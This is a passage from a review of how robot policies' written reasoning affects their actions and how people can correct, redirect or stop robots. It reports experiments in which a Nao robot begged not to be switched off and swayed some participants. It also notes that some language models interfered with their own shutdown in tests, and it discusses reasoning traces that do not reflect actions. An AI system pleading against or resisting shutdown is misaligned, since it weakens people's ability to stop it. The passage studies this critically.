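The main test compares the last two rows. The robot had the same wrong instruction and the same starting positions in both, but correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. If the text had only repeated what the camera showed, replacing it would have made no difference. Success rose on all ten tasks, though very unevenly. It went from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from zero to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

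Even with correct reasoning, the robot's success rate was still 38.0 points below normal. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction may have continued to influence the arm directly, or its conflict with the reasoning may have disrupted the policy. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around the reasoning trace, which may have lowered success too, but nobody measured the effect of that duplication alone. The experiment shows that the text influences the action, but not how much each of these possible causes contributed to the remaining loss.

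Errors in the written reasoning affect the arm's actions, just as corrections do. Wrong object names in the text lowered success by 20.8 points even when the instruction was right.

The size of the effect depends on the tasks. In an earlier set of runs, swapping names in the text lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the standard form of the task determines more of what the robot should do. A half-cleared table resembles LIBERO-Goal, since the robot could sensibly take a plate, the bowl or the cup next. Changing "cup" to "bowl" in the text would also be consistent with the owner's instruction to clear the table. Her edit may therefore be more likely to work than the corrections in the last row.

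### Correctability and actionability

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) name two of the properties at issue in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. *Correctability* is whether someone can detect unreliable reasoning and improve it while the policy is writing. *Actionability* is whether such corrections change behaviour meaningfully and in the intended direction. They measured both in a driving system and in DeepThinkVLA.

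For the corrections, they built a second model called TRUST. It reads the camera image and the unfinished text, and estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the next word:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (word's score − average score))

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the text will turn out correct if the policy writes that word next, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the policy would write that it is "holding" the cup with probability 0.8 and "approaching" it with probability 0.2. If the scores are −0.1 and 0.1 and β is 10, the weights become 0.8 × exp(−1) = 0.29 and 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.54. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.35 for "holding" and 0.65 for "approaching". The correction doesn't change the policy itself, so any difference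 in its behaviour comes from the text.

The corrections mostly worked in simulated traffic with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5 from the camera images. It also reduced collisions in 300 hard cases from 46 to 32, a drop of 30.4%.

The hard cases were those in which the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Choosing cases where a system did badly favours any second attempt, because some of the bad results were bad luck. But Karnik and colleagues also generated four complete texts and used the one that TRUST rated highest, and this left the collision rate on the same 300 cases at 15.33%. The improvement on hard cases is therefore probably not just luck. The rates also imply that collisions in the other 588 cases rose from 98 to 104. The overall rate therefore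 fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not a significant change, and nobody has shown that the correction makes driving safer in general.

Karnik and colleagues also found that statements about braking in the hard cases rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. Part of this increase would have occurred even if the text had no effect, because a car that writes "slow down" more often will also write it more often when it is already slowing. A better sign is that the car's average excess over the recorded speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second.

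### A robot arm that seldom did what it wrote

The same method, TRUST, gave a very different result for the simulated arm. Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks with extra objects and altered lighting and textures. Correct claims about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 episodes barely changed, going from 78.86% to 78.26%. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

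They then checked whether the gripper did what the text announced. When the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way during the next chunk 9.0% of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76.1% of the time. TRUST raised the share of right movements to 14.0%. These figures may overstate the mismatch between text and action, since the policy can reasonably write "pick up the bowl" while the hand is still travelling towards the bowl. But travel doesn't explain the wrong movements. After writing that it would release an object, the robot closed its fingers nearly three times as often as it opened them.

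In a further test of 100 episodes, they replaced the policy's text altogether:

| Text supplied to the policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Claims about grasping reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Chosen action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences from the first row is statistically significant. With 100 episodes, an effect of several points could have gone unnoticed, but if the arm had been following the plan, correct reasoning should have clearly outperformed gibberish. Removing the text did change the gripper command in 18.6% of chunks, though some of these changes may have arisen only because the two runs had drifted apart. The text thus appears to influence the arm without directing it, so DeepThinkVLA was correctable in these tests but showed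 little actionability.

### Two results from one policy

Trinh and colleagues found that correct text rescued DeepThinkVLA's performance, while Karnik and colleagues found that it made little difference. Both can be right because the teams changed different words under different conditions.

The most obvious difference between the two studies is which part of the text changed. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, while TRUST mainly improved claims about grasping and the next action. Object names in TRUST were already correct 94.4% of the time and didn't improve. The policy has a camera on the arm's wrist, so it can probably detect whether the gripper is holding something without relying on what it wrote, but a camera can't show which of ten possible tasks somebody wants done. Karnik and colleagues cite an earlier version of Trinh and colleagues' work, in which the actions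 were sensitive to object names but not to spatial terms or sentence order.

Object names can't be the whole explanation, because changing them had no detectable effect in the test of 100 episodes either. The benchmark is probably much of the reason for the missing effect. LIBERO-Plus mixes four sets of tasks, and only about a quarter of the 1,509 episodes came from the set in which language alone determines the goal. If the 100 episodes had a similar mix, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured on the four sets would average about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues' result is compatible with a loss of up to 5 points, so a small discrepancy remains. The altered scenes or a different way of changing the names might explain it.

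The results also depend on whether the instruction is right. In Karnik and colleagues' tests it always was, so the policy could still get the goal from the instruction when the text was wrong. The 47.8-point recovery came from episodes in which the instruction was wrong and only the text named the right goal. A fairer comparison with Karnik and colleagues' results is the 20.8-point loss when the instruction was right and the text was wrong.

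The results suggest that DeepThinkVLA uses its text mostly for information it can't get elsewhere. If an owner changed "pick up the cup" to "pick up the bowl", the arm might well follow the edit, because the image doesn't determine which object to pick up. Changing "I am holding the cup" to "I am not holding the cup" would probably do nothing. The effect of editing "the cup is half full" is hard to predict. Like a claim about grasping, it describes the scene, but the camera may not be able to pick out black coffee in a dark mug. Researchers could settle much of this by changing both object names and claims about grasping in the same LIBERO-Goal episodes.

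Other policies may behave differently. Trinh and colleagues describe tests by Huang and colleagues in which a policy called GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. The makers of a humanoid would therefore have to test their own policy and retest it after retraining.

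Slow correction is a separate problem. With TRUST running, DeepThinkVLA took 4.4 seconds to produce each chunk, which is longer than a reach. The driving system took about 81% longer than usual. Corrections at this speed could help an owner between one dish and the next, but not while the robot's hand was closing on her cup.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Reasoning may improve a robot's performance without reflecting how the robot chooses its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. A driving model might perform better because it learned from written explanations, or because writing gives it more computation before it acts, even if the sentences it writes don't determine the route.

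To see whether better driving comes with better explanations, researchers compared Alpamayo before and after a training stage that rewards good driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether it fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a better route even when its reasoning had not changed or did not fit the scene, so better driving did not guarantee better explanations.

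Foutter and colleagues then define what a fully faithful policy would look like. In their model, information passes along a single chain:

camera image → description → justification → decision → route

Each link depends only on the one before it. If engineers overwrote the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, because the image could affect the route only through that decision.

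Testing a policy this way requires many interventions, so they use a cheaper check for training. A second model examines five pairs of items and gives each pair a 1 if they are consistent and a 0 if they are not. Four of the pairs are the links in the chain, and the fifth compares the justification directly with the route. The trace passes only if the product is 1:

consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

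Consistent text is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A fully faithful policy must pass if the judgments are accurate, because items that each really come from the one before will not contradict each other. But an unfaithful policy can also pass. For example, a robot might always reach for whatever is on the left end of the table, as it did in training. If an empty cup is there, the robot might write, "There is a cup on the left. It is empty, so it can go. Take the cup," and then take it. The description is true, the justification fits the description and the movement fits the decision, so all five checks give a 1. But if the cup were full and the robot wrote, "It is full, so leave it," the hand would still go left.

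The check can still catch many bad explanations. Foutter and colleagues used it as a reward in training a driving policy, then tested the policy on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Of its traces, 61.4% were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a policy rewarded only for accurate routes, but its error in predicting the route was about 4% larger. Gemini judged the consistency, and the checking model was trained on Gemini's judgments, so some of the gain may reflect biases in those judgments. In a sample of 100 traces, though, Gemini agreed with a majority of human annotators on 87% to 95% of the clear cases.

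Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, to see whether the text and the route would both respond. Their policy's text and route both responded properly, with a matching justification, in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. Their policy's text responded to 18.2% of the hazards and its route to 31.8%. If the two were unrelated, both would still respond in 0.182 × 0.318 = 5.8% of scenes. So few cases can't show whether the reasoning was governing the route. In all these tests, the policy only predicted routes and no car followed them, so the tests also don't show how it would have reacted to the results of its own driving.

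### Carrying out only what matches the plan

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and reject any movement that doesn't fit its written plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for a simulated arm. They trained the policy π0 to write a plan and mark the step it is working on. On familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow them. For example, the robot might write that it was picking up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese.

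The filter starts with ten different movement sequences that the policy generates for the current step. The software simulates the result of each, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares a picture of the result with the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

| Test | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
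| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |
| Changed background and camera position | 25% | 45% |

The filter can only choose among movements that the policy proposes. If one sequence in ten matches the plan, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will match is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only one in a hundred matches, the chance is below 10%. Consistent with this, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 0% and 2% of trials on two of the new combinations, and the filter raised both to only 4%.

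The filter adds time and computation. The average time per movement step rose from 147 milliseconds with one proposed sequence to 347 with ten. Each query to GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds, though the queries ran in the background while the policy generated more sequences. The filter also requires a prediction of what each movement would do. Wu and colleagues made these predictions with copies of the same simulator in which they tested the robot, so the predictions were much better than would be likely with a real robot. For use outside simulation, they suggest a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the workspace. For a humanoid, the prediction would also have to include balance, because a movement that puts the bowl in the right place in the picture may still make the robot fall over.

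Such a filter discards movements that don't match the policy's text, though it doesn't make the policy's reasoning faithful. For the owner, this may be just as good as faithful reasoning, because she wants to know whether "bowl to sink" on the display means that the bowl will go to the sink. If she could edit the plan, the filter would also reject movements that contradicted her edit. Pausing for several seconds before each dish would make the robot slow, but it would give her time to read the next step and object. If she overlooked a mistake in the plan, such as taking the coffee, the filter would make the robot more likely to carry it out.

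### Reasoning without words

Some developers now doubt that robots should reason in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that a sentence covers too long a period in too little detail. "Pick up the cup," for example, applies to many successive chunks of movement but gives little detail about what the hand should do in the next one. Words are also poor at describing exact shapes, angles and forces.

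Their policy instead produces a short series of vectors before it acts, and never turns them into text. To keep the vectors from becoming a code that only one network can use, they train the policy with a second copy of the model, which changes more slowly and must use the vectors to predict the right movements. This tests whether the reasoning helps another copy of the model act, but not whether a person could understand it.

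The results give developers a reason to adopt this approach. On a set of simulated tasks with changed objects, positions, wording and goals, average success rose from 58.0% with π0.5 to 64.0%. Most of the gain came when objects had moved or the goal had changed. On physical robots, success on parts of tasks was higher than with π0.5 by 40.4% on the TX-G2, a variant compatible with AgiBot's G2, and by 26.3% on the HSR. These comparisons don't show how far the vectors determine which object the robot chooses.

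Other policies replace text with numbers or images. In Fast-in-Slow, which Trinh and colleagues mention, a slow reasoning system passes numerical features to a fast system that acts, much as the planner in Figure's Helix 02 does. CoT-VLA predicts future camera images. An owner who saw a predicted image of her cup in the sink could object, but she couldn't correct the image as easily as a sentence.

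If a robot reasoned in vectors instead of words, a person could read its plan only if engineers built a translator. To change the plan, she would also need to translate her edits back into vectors. Researchers would have to test the translator as they test written reasoning. They could change "cup" to "bowl" in the translation, convert the sentence back into vectors, and see which object the robot reaches for.

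## Experiments on correcting, redirecting and stopping a robot

Most owners are more likely to turn down a robot's suggestion, say what they want changed, push its arm or press stop than to edit its written plan. Researchers have tested all of these with people, mostly using robot arms and simulations, and a few teams have built humanoids that take new commands while they move. A gentle correction gives the robot more information about what somebody wants than pressing stop, but usually takes longer.

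### Accepting and rejecting proposals

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether robots could learn a person's priorities from yes-or-no answers. In a browser game, a person commanded three simulated scouts that had to cross an unknown map of 400 squares. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map or collect gold. The game showed the person how much each goal mattered, as percentages that added up to 100, but didn't give the scouts this information.

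In each round, every scout proposed a route, which the person could only accept or reject. The scouts then updated their estimate of the percentages and acted on it without proposing again. Allowing more proposals would have let the person keep rejecting routes until the right one came up, which would have amounted to controlling the scouts remotely.

The scouts started by giving each goal 25%. They assumed that the person was more likely to accept a route if the priorities favoured including it in the plan. After each answer, they changed their weights by a rule much like the one for learning from a push:

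new weights = old weights + step × (results of the option chosen − results the scouts expected)

Suppose only time and exploration matter, with a weight of 0.5 each, and a scout proposes a short cut. Taking it would score 1 for time and 0 for exploration, while refusing it would score 0 for time and 1 for exploration. The scouts treat the two answers as equally likely, so the expected score is 0.5 for time and 0.5 for exploration. If the person refuses and the step size is 0.2, the weight on time falls to 0.4 and the weight on exploration rises to 0.6.

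The scouts also assumed that the person was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the scouts calculated how each combination would have changed their weights. They then shifted their weights further in the direction that distinguished the actual answers from the other seven combinations.

Yuan and colleagues divided 135 students into three equal groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also read a brief reason, such as the route being among the best for saving time. The third read the brief reason and a full explanation of what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' priorities were changing.

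They measured alignment in both directions. To see what the scouts had learned, they compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true one. To see how well people understood the scouts, they regularly asked them to estimate the scouts' current percentages, and compared that ranking with the scouts' own. The score was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of goals in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

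Four goals make six pairs, so a ranking with five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order scores (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Random rankings score zero on average.

| What people saw | How well scouts learned the person's priorities (τ) | People's estimates of the scouts' priorities | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | No improvement during the game | 20.8 minutes |
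| Brief reasons | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | Improved, and were the most accurate | 32.3 minutes |

Ignoring ties, these values of τ mean that the scouts put 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs in the right order. All the scouts used the same learning rule, so the explanations must have worked by changing people's answers. Someone who knows that a scout is taking a short cut to save time can reject the short cut for that reason, without having to guess the reason from a line on a map. This is some of the best evidence that helping people read a robot also helps them manage it.

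Full explanations helped people estimate the scouts' priorities, but the scouts did not learn significantly more than they did with brief reasons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people were too busy to use the extra detail, or that yes-or-no answers were too coarse to convey what they had understood. The improvement in people's estimates is also less impressive because the full explanations described how the scouts' priorities were changing, which came close to giving people the answer. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination.

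The game was simpler than a real kitchen in two ways. The scouts knew all four possible goals in advance, and the players could read their own priorities off the screen. A robot's owner has probably never assigned percentages to her priorities, such as not wasting coffee. Yuan and colleagues also excluded 13 players with outlying results, which may make the groups look more consistent than they were.

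### Deciding when to ask

The players answered about 16 rounds of proposals, and few owners would put up with that while a robot cleared the table. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a method called BALI that asks only when the answer is worth the interruption. A language model lists goals that would fit what the person has said and done, with a probability *p* for each, so nobody has to supply a fixed list. The robot asks a question if

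−Σ *p* log *p* > C × log *n*

The left side is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all goals are equally likely. On the right, *n* is the number of goals and C is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum.

Suppose "clear the table" means "take everything" with probability 0.9 and "leave the coffee" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 and log 2 is 0.69, so the robot asks a question only if C is below 0.47. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it asks whenever C is below 0.97. It chooses the question whose possible answers would most reduce its uncertainty, such as "Have you finished your coffee?"

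The rule does not account for how serious a mistake would be. It gives the same result for a 10% chance of pouring away the coffee as for a 10% chance of putting a bowl on the wrong shelf, although the owner can easily move the bowl. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the stakes affect whether the robot should wait. BALI made significantly fewer mistakes in cooking tasks than methods that used only words or only actions. Most of the tests were simulations, and the person and robot took turns, so nobody had to interrupt a moving arm.

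People also show what they mean by where they look. For *HEIR*, a collection of household recordings, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 17 people wear gaze-tracking glasses while asking for help from a two-armed wheeled robot controlled by an operator. The researchers then tested how well a vision-language model could work out each request. It identified the right locations 20% of the time from the words alone, 55% with the robot's camera view, 71% when it also had the view from the person's glasses, and 78% when it also knew where in that view the person was looking.

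Assuming that people look at the centre of their view gave 71%, so measuring gaze added about six percentage points. Most of the improvement came from sharing the person's view, which often includes objects that the robot can't see. An owner who says "not that one" while looking at her cup would benefit from such a system only if she was wearing the glasses. Even then, the model would get the location wrong more than one time in five.

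### Changing a movement by speech

A robot that knows the goal still has to determine how to move. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a system that lets people change the position, speed and force of a planned movement by talking. A language model receives the path as a list of points, each labelled with the nearest part of the person's body. The model turns a remark such as "Go slower" into a multiplier, which doubles or halves the value by default. No single remark can change the value more than threefold. The robot then confirms the change aloud or, if the remark was unclear, asks a question.

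Eighteen people aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE with a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot scratched their forearm, fed them apple sauce and wiped their arm with a dry cloth. For each task, they also tried a version that obeyed without speaking and one that paused as if it were listening but changed nothing.

With either working version, people brought the scratching tool to a marked spot and made the feeding three to four times faster. The spoken replies did not significantly change how successful or in control people felt. But people found the talking version more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and said they could more easily tell what had changed. All 18 preferred it. BRIDGE asked a question after 17% of remarks. People liked the questions more consistently than the confirmations, which one participant thought would become annoying.

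With the version that ignored corrections, people noticed when the scratching stayed in the wrong place, and they rated the task a failure. But when they asked for a different pressure from the cloth, they rated the task a success even though the robot had not changed it, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for BRIDGE. Some said they had felt the pressure change. So when the effect of a correction is hard to feel or see, a person's belief that it worked is poor evidence that it did.

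A spoken confirmation doesn't solve this problem. In BRIDGE, the language model writes the confirmation along with the change, before the arm carries it out. If the force controller then failed, the robot would still have said it would press more gently. It would be safer for the robot to measure the force after the change and report it.

### Redirecting a humanoid in mid-movement

The arm pauses while BRIDGE edits its existing path. A walking humanoid can't simply pause, and its policy may have planned only a second or so ahead. *TextOp* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user of a Unitree G1 type commands such as "wave left hand" or "punch", and replace one with another while the robot is moving.

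The system's motion generator runs on an external computer. Every 0.16 seconds, it uses the current command and the previous two frames to produce the next eight frames, which cover 0.16 seconds of movement. A controller on the robot tracks those frames 50 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. A new command therefore waits at most 0.16 seconds for the generator's next run, plus the time needed to compute and send the result. In *CLIFT*, the wait for the next chunk could last up to 1.6 seconds.

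Switching commands is also a physical problem for a two-legged robot, because it may have to go from a jump to a wave. To prepare the controller for this, Xie and colleagues generated more than 31 hours of movement from random sequences of commands and added it to the training data. They report smooth transitions on the real robot, including between dancing and jumping.

TextOp's generator doesn't take camera images as input. Someone could use it to make the robot lower its arm, but it couldn't act on "leave the cup" because it doesn't represent any cups. It also bases each new stretch of movement on the one it planned before, not on the robot's actual posture, so if somebody pushed the robot, only the controller would respond. *OMG* (2026) extends this kind of control on the G1 to audio and to combinations of text and sound, and shows the robot following commands that change over time. Its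 demonstrations also concern how the body moves.

A correction may also require something the robot can't do. Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026) point out in *Sample, Simulate, Select* that a controller that tracks movements can't replan one that is physically impossible. Their software generates several versions of each requested movement, simulates them all on a G1 and keeps the one that works best. The real robot completed all 177 movements that passed this check and was still standing at the end. But the method could not fix commands that lower the pelvis, although a generator trained on movements adapted to the robot could carry them out. This exception matters to designers because crouching or sitting down would be an obvious way for a humanoid to make itself safe.

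People can also redirect a humanoid by moving its goals instead of describing a movement. Operators of Nadia, a research humanoid, can create new behaviour on the spot by setting where the robot should stand and where its hands should go. They have used this method to guide it through a push door and to make it pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The method draws on *coactive design*, in which designers chart each step of a task to find where the person and the robot depend on each other. An operator who saw a hand goal on the coffee cup could move that goal to a plate before the arm moved. The method suits a trained operator with a screen better than an owner at the table.

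### Settling a disagreement by force

When a person and a robot hold the same object, each can sense where the other is trying to go. In *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent*, Rysbek, Li and colleagues had ten people carry a tray with a UR10e arm to one of three places half a metre away. Neither partner was given the other's goal, and they could communicate only by pushing and pulling.

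The robot worked in one of three modes. As a follower, it waited until it had recognised the person's goal and then helped. With a soft goal, it pushed towards its own destination but gave way if the person resisted strongly enough. With a hard goal, it pushed harder when it detected a conflict and stopped only if the opposing force became unsafe. In every mode, it changed its force over 0.2 seconds to give the person time to react.

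As a follower, the robot worked as intended in 16 of 20 trials. In three of the other four, the person had mixed up the goals, and in the fourth, the person pushed too weakly for the robot to recognise the direction. With a hard goal, the robot took the tray to its own destination in 78 of 90 trials. Of the other 12, eight ended in a safety stop and four ended without the tray reaching the robot's goal. The researchers also gave people goals that they could give up, so the robot didn't necessarily overpower the person in all 78 trials.

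A hard goal can be useful when the robot knows about an obstacle behind the person, but it would be unacceptable when an owner is pulling her own cup back. The soft goal seems a better default for a home, with hard goals only for a short list of dangers. Designers also have to choose how much force makes the robot give way. If a frail person can't exert that much force, she can't correct the robot at all.

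Such a disagreement can also upset a humanoid's balance. Cardona and colleagues note that mismatched intentions can make the person and robot unstable as a pair. They recommend that the software estimating the person's intent also report the uncertainty of its estimate, so that the controller can act more cautiously. In their review, they found that researchers usually improve control, intent estimation and models of people separately. A humanoid needs all three at once to tell a correction from a stumble.

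An operator can also take over the whole body by teleoperation. This gives direct control but, as Xie and colleagues point out, requires somebody's constant involvement. The takeover itself is also awkward, because the operator's hands will rarely be in the same position as the robot's. If the robot copied her posture at once, an arm holding out a full cup might snap back to its side. Either the software has to bring the two postures together gradually, or she has to match the robot's posture first. Both take time that she may not have in an emergency.

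### How a correction goes wrong

A robot can hear every word of a correction and still misunderstand it, for example, if its owner says "not that one, leave it" as its arm moves towards her coffee.

The robot may misread her and leave the bowl instead. The model in *HEIR* would often make this mistake without the view from her glasses. Repeating the object aloud ("leaving the cup") takes the robot about a second and lets her catch the error if the arm waits.

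It may also apply the correction too widely and never clear a cup again. BRIDGE deals with part of this problem by limiting a change to one region of the body. If somebody asks for more speed near the wrist, the system multiplies the speed at a distance *d* from the wrist, in metres, by

1 + (*k* − 1) × exp(−*d*² / (2 × 0.07²))

With *k* = 2, the speed doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 centimetres from it and by 14% at 14 centimetres. A household robot would need similar limits on which objects and occasions a correction covers. "Leave it" might apply to this cup, to every cup with something in it, or only until the owner has finished. The robot can't tell which from the words alone, so it should probably assume the narrowest meaning and ask about the rest later.

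A robot may obey an instruction at first and forget it later, so the failure is easy to overlook. TextOp's generator receives only the current command and 0.04 seconds of previous movement. If a user types "keep your left arm down" and then "walk", nothing in the second command keeps the arm down. BRIDGE keeps earlier changes in the path, but its language model receives only the most recent exchange, so it can undo the last change more reliably than one from several remarks ago. A humanoid's planner could also lose an instruction such as "leave the cup" if it makes a new plan from each camera image. Once the plates are gone, it would have only an image of a table with one cup on it and the instruction to clear the table. To prevent this, designers would have to store "leave the cup" where every later plan must take it into account.

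Finally, the owner may tell the robot to leave the cup, and a guest may then tell it to take the cup. TextOp would follow whoever typed last. BRIDGE would combine the orders, so "faster" from one person (× 2) and "slower" from another (× 0.5) would leave the speed unchanged. The experiments gave each robot only one person to obey, so they don't show how people would react to either outcome. One reasonable rule is to let anyone stop the robot but only the owner restart it. A child could then keep interrupting the housework, but that is usually less serious than a robot ignoring a guest's warning.

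### How early a signal must come

All of these corrections depend on the person having enough time. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres per second, the owner needs one second to notice the movement and press a stop button, and the arm then takes 0.2 seconds to halt. The hand could travel 0.6 metres in those 1.2 seconds. A 40-centimetre reach takes 0.8 seconds, so if the first sign of the reach is the movement itself, the hand gets to the cup before she can stop it.

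She therefore needs a signal before the arm moves. Suppose the hand should stop at least 10 centimetres short of the cup. It covers the first 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds, so the signal has to come at least 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 seconds before the reach begins. More generally:

warning time = reaction + speaking + processing + halting − (distance − safety margin) / speed

Speech needs much more warning than a button:

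| Correction | Time until the hand stops | Possible travel at 0.5 m/s | Warning needed before the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a stop button | 1.2 s | 0.60 m | 0.6 s |
| Saying "stop" (0.4 s), detected at once | 1.6 s | 0.80 m | 1.0 s |
| Saying "not the cup" (1 s), after which the arm halts at once | 2.2 s | 1.10 m | 1.6 s |
| The same words, but the arm keeps moving while software works out the change (1.7 s) | 3.9 s | 1.95 m | 3.3 s |

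BRIDGE takes an average of 1.7 seconds to change the robot's movement after a person finishes speaking. It avoids the worst case by pausing the arm during this delay, but it doesn't pause the arm while the person is still speaking.

The calculation slightly overstates the distance, because an arm that slows evenly over 0.2 seconds travels five centimetres while halting, not ten. The assumed reaction time matters far more. If one second is the average, many people will need longer, and someone who takes two seconds to reach the button would need 1.6 seconds of warning. A humanoid in mid-step may also take longer to halt, because it has to put its foot down and steady itself. If that takes 0.7 seconds, every figure in the last column rises by half a second.

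A more legible reach can't save enough time. In the earlier example with two cups, the detour made the target fairly clear after a quarter of the reach instead of half, which would save 0.2 seconds here. A projected spot or a short announcement can come as early as the designer likes, but it helps only if the planner has already chosen the next object and the arm then goes to the object indicated.

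Moving more slowly also helps. If the hand moved at 0.25 metres per second or less, and the owner recognised the target as soon as the arm started, she could stop the hand 10 centimetres short of the cup without any warning. At BRIDGE's limit of 0.1 metres per second, the first 30 centimetres take three seconds, which is long enough for every correction in the table except the last. But a robot that always moved so slowly would take a long time to clear a table.

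A better compromise would be for the robot to move at normal speed and pause 10 centimetres from any object that somebody may still be using. If the owner recognised the target halfway through the reach, at 0.4 seconds, she would not be able to stop the robot until 1.6 seconds after the reach began. The hand would get to the pausing point at 0.6 seconds, so it would have to wait there for one second. Pausing only at the cup would therefore add one second to the whole job.

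### Hesitating at the switch

The calculation assumes that she wants to press the button and knows how. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot could make people reluctant to switch it off. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid that an experimenter secretly controlled. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid.

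Of the 43 people who heard the Nao robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. People who switched it off waited 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Those who left it on gave reasons such as pity, respect for what it wanted, curiosity and fear of doing something wrong.

Nao also chatted and joked with some participants during the tasks and kept strictly to business with others. The robot's manner did not significantly change how many people left it on. Among people who heard an objection, those who had met the businesslike robot hesitated longer, 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden emotional plea conflicted with the impression these people had formed. The times varied widely, so a few very slow participants may account for much of this difference.

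The participants had little reason to switch the robot off. Leaving it on harmed nobody, and some said they did so because the instruction gave them a choice. An owner whose robot is about to spill coffee on a laptop would probably act faster. Still, the plea changed the decision of more than a quarter of the participants, so it could delay an owner by a few seconds even when the robot is about to do damage.

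Many people also struggled to work the off switch, a more practical problem that receives less attention. The experimenter had shown everyone the button at the start and explained that they had to hold it down, but only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch Nao off succeeded on the first attempt, and 11 needed help. If a robot can move around a home, a switch that about half its users can't work the first time is probably a bigger danger than users feeling pity for the robot.

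Related experiments also found reluctance, although none is an exact replication. In a 2007 study by Bartneck and colleagues, a cat-like robot begged participants not to switch it off. According to IEEE Spectrum, they hesitated for 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and for 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. They believed that switching it off would erase its memory and personality. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* adds that all of them eventually switched it off, with a scientist watching. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

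Oberlender and Erel's experiment shows that a robot can affect people without pleading or looking human. Forty students sorted screws while an industrial arm moved as if watching them, and then they switched it off. For half of them, the motors cut out at once, and most described this as the robot dying. For the others, the arm first folded up slowly, and most said it had gone to sleep. This second group also rated the robot more likeable and intelligent than the first group did. Everyone pressed the button before seeing how the arm shut down, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gentler shutdown would make people more willing to press it next time.

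A humanoid needs two separate controls, because a slow shutdown would be useless in an emergency and cutting power to a standing robot could make it fall. One control should halt the hands at once while the robot keeps its balance. The other can let the robot put down what it is holding and sit before the power goes off. Neither should give the robot a chance to object. Both should work even if the planner doesn't comply, because some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests.

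## What deployed humanoids have shown

By late 2026, most humanoids with jobs work behind barriers or perform short routines for crowds. A few have begun to enter homes.

### Where they work and how far away people stay

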